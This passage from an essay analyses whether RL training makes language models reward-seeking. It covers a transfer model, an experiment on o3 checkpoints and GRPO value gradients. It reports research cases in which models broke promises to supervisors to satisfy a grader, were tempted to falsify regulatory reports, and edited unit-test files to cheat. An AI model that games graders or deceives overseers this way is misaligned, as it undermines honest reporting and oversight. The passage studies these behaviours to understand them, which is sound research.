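Training on more environments can favor reward-seeking if it transfers between them better than ordinary skills do. Suppose there are 100 environments, and a gain in reward-seeking skill in one brings 5 percent of that gain in each of the others. The skill then improves about six times as fast as it would in one environment alone. If ordinary skills transfer at only 0.5 percent, they improve about 1.5 times as fast. Reward-seeking can therefore become dominant when a model trains on many environments, even if it would not in any one of them alone. In the model's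 simulations, training on more varied environments can offset a lower starting rate of reward-seeking. The boundary between the conditions where reward-seeking becomes dominant and those where it does not is close to a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales.

Turner had described the same mechanism in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He wrote that if an agent solves mazes and writes sonnets, both tasks may reinforce thoughts about reward, while each reinforces the skills specific to it only narrowly. He added that this training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

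The most important assumptions in *Physics of RL* are that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and that it transfers at least as well as ordinary skills. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic probably transfers well too, without being reward-seeking. If such general abilities transfer as well as reasoning about graders, more varied training won't necessarily favour reward-seeking. The essay proposes checking the assumptions by training language models in which an experimenter has set the starting rates and advantages. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, uses a different simple model to support the point about starting rates, that what a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to try first.

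### An experiment on OpenAI's o3

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested a language model at several points during its reinforcement learning. Of the 2026 experiments, this one bears most directly on Turner's forecast. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. This definition is closer to that of pursuit than to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer.

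Højmark and colleagues changed those beliefs by further training the model on invented documents, such as blog posts and company memos. One copy was trained on documents in which, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. For another copy, the preferences were swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the model had no example to imitate. The researchers avoided putting the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognize a test and act as it thought the testers wanted.

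Setting two parties against each other solves a problem that they met in early trials. A model that wants to please its users may infer that users like whatever the grader likes, so a model that adopts the grader's style could be serving either. With opposed preferences it has to choose. The measure is

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, other party does not) − logit R(grader does not want f, other party does)

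where f is a feature such as double quotation marks, R is how often the feature appears in the model's code, and "logit" converts a rate into log-odds. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users came out as slightly favouring the grader. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned toward the grader. That explanation is plausible, but it means a small positive Δ is weak evidence.

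They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Each checkpoint required 36 separate rounds of training on documents. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader over users, leadership or a fictional European law rose during the run. Its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints were not just more responsive to documents in general. The rise was clear on the short Python tasks and one other set, and results were mixed on two more.

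In the most striking test, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by using it. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished. The table gives the rate of broken promises.

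| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's choice depended on what it believed the grader wanted, and it sometimes stated the conflict in its reasoning. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

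The honesty column is the closest the experiment comes to the pizza test. In it, the grader favors keeping the promise, leadership wants the task done, and the late checkpoint gives up the task about nine times in ten. But a well-behaved model would also keep the promise, and both versions of the documents may have made honesty more prominent. In the early checkpoint, both versions lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. The difference between the columns is the strong evidence, because neither honesty nor diligence alone would produce it.

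Turner's prediction survives this result, but his broader thesis looks weaker. The o3 checkpoints did not have to interfere with a reward signal, and the experiment was not designed to offer them reward for nothing. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for itself from one that wants it as a means to something else, so it cannot show that the checkpoints "intrinsically and primarily" value reward. The experiment does show that a model from a real training run chose actions for their expected effect on a grader's verdict, and did so more as training went on. The result comes from one run of one family of models on short tasks, and the extra training on documents may have had side effects that the researchers didn't look for.

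OpenAI has not published the algorithm behind o3, so a second result gives better evidence that reward-seeking doesn't require a critic's gradient. Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with unit tests, which either pass or fail and so have no gradient. The model learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues then applied their method to it, using documents that never mentioned this trick. On short tasks, the model shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same reinforcement learning increased the shift in another open model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 points to 15. Cheating on tests apparently taught gpt-oss-120b something more general about satisfying graders, though not every model learns this to the same degree.

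Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic probed the activations of its model Claude Fable 5 and found that the model represents training environments differently according to how easily it can hack them. The difference grew during training. When the researchers altered the activations to counteract the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) concludes that current models' misalignment is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

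### Value gradients without a critic

Asadulaev and colleagues argue that a language model trained without a critic still gets something like a critic's gradient. They want to explain why GRPO works so well even though it gives every token in an answer the same score, which ought to make it hard to work out which of several thousand tokens mattered. They say the *backward pass*, the calculation that traces the training signal back through the network to each weight, already contains information about value.

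They begin with a simplified model of text generation in which everything is smooth. Each action is a differentiable function of the state and some independent noise, and so are the next state and the reward. One can then ask how the return R_t from step t onward would change if the state at that step shifted slightly. This slope is the *costate*:

λ_t = ∂R_t/∂s_t

If a small shift in one direction would raise the return by twice its size, the costate in that direction is 2. The calculation runs backward from the end of the text, and each step adds the effect on the immediate reward to the effect on everything later:

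λ_t = Dr + γ (Df)ᵀ λ_{t+1}

Here Dr is the total effect of the state on the immediate reward, and Df is its total effect on the next state, including the effect through the action. A single costate depends on the sampled noise, but its average over that noise equals the slope of the true value function, ∂V/∂s. This follows from standard calculus under the assumptions.

Asadulaev and colleagues connect it with PPO and GRPO by rewriting the score-function update as a pathwise one, using the fact that the two estimators are equal on average. This step requires noise of a fixed shape, advantages treated as constants, and inactive clipping.

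Their formula for this step has a gap. It multiplies each token's advantage by a reward for that token. In ordinary GRPO the only reward comes at the end of the answer, so the formula gives zero for every earlier token, whereas GRPO updates them all. Replacing the token's reward with the true value of each action fixes this and gives the familiar equality, applied at every token.

Real tokens break the smooth model, because a small change in the network's state does not slightly change the token it picks. The backward pass therefore misses the route by which a state influences later text through the chosen token. But it keeps another route. In a transformer, the network design behind most language models, each position can read the internal states of earlier positions directly, through a mechanism called *attention*, and this route is differentiable. The missing part at a given step is at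 most

C · √( H / log|V| )

where H is the entropy of the model's choice at that step, |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and C is a constant that depends on the network. With a vocabulary of 100,000, an entropy of 0.1 makes the root about 0.09, and an entropy of 2 makes it about 0.42. The errors of later steps add up, each multiplied by how strongly attention passes signals between positions. So the bound can become loose over a long answer, and without a value for C it shows how the error scales but not how large it is.

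The approximation is also worst where it would matter most, when entropy is high. Entropy is low when the next token is almost certain, such as a closing bracket, and high when the answer could go several ways, as when a model might or might not start reasoning about its grader. That choice affects the rest of the answer through the chosen tokens, an effect the backward pass misses. The proof also relies on the immediate terms agreeing on average. This follows from its assumption that the noise has a fixed shape, which a choice among separate tokens doesn't satisfy.

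The experiments are modest. Asadulaev and colleagues took 20 checkpoints from the pretraining of a small model, OLMo-2 1B, and gave each a few steps of GRPO on a task with one-token answers. The prompt contained a label from A to D, and the reward was the probability that the model gave to the same label. They wanted to predict which checkpoints would improve most. Their predictor multiplies the strength of the value signal, less an estimate of its error, by the *headroom*:

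(1/α) log E[e^{αR}] − E[R]

Headroom measures how much a model could gain by producing the good answers it already gives more often. With α = 1 and a reward of 1 for success, it is about 0.007 for a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time, 0.12 at 50 percent and 0.004 at 99 percent. The rank correlation between the predictor and the actual gains was about 0.60. Adding the checkpoint's initial reward to the predictor gave a correlation of about 0.73 with its final reward, though some of that correlation is expected because a model that starts well tends to finish well.

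The answers were one token long, so the task hardly tests whether attention carries credit across a long text, which is the part of the hypothesis that concerns real language models. Asadulaev and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is partly a toy, with a reward chosen so that they could measure costates exactly.

The hypothesis narrows the contrast between score-function and pathwise updates, though mostly by extending an equality that already held on average. DDPG and language-model training still differ in their evaluators. DDPG's actor follows a learned critic, including its errors. In a language model, the value gradient would be the slope of the true return with respect to the model's internal state, so there is no critic whose mistakes the model could learn, although a flawed grader's mistakes still reach it through the reward. The value gradient also exists only during training,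 and its presence there doesn't imply that the finished model computes anything like it when answering a question.

Some researchers have started to train language models pathwise. Asadulaev and colleagues cite Soft-GRPO, a 2025 method that replaces sampled tokens with smooth mixtures so that gradients can pass through them, and reportedly beats the discrete version. To find out whether the kind of update affects how much a language model cares about its grader, researchers could train the same model both ways against the same differentiable grader, then apply the test that Højmark and colleagues used on o3.
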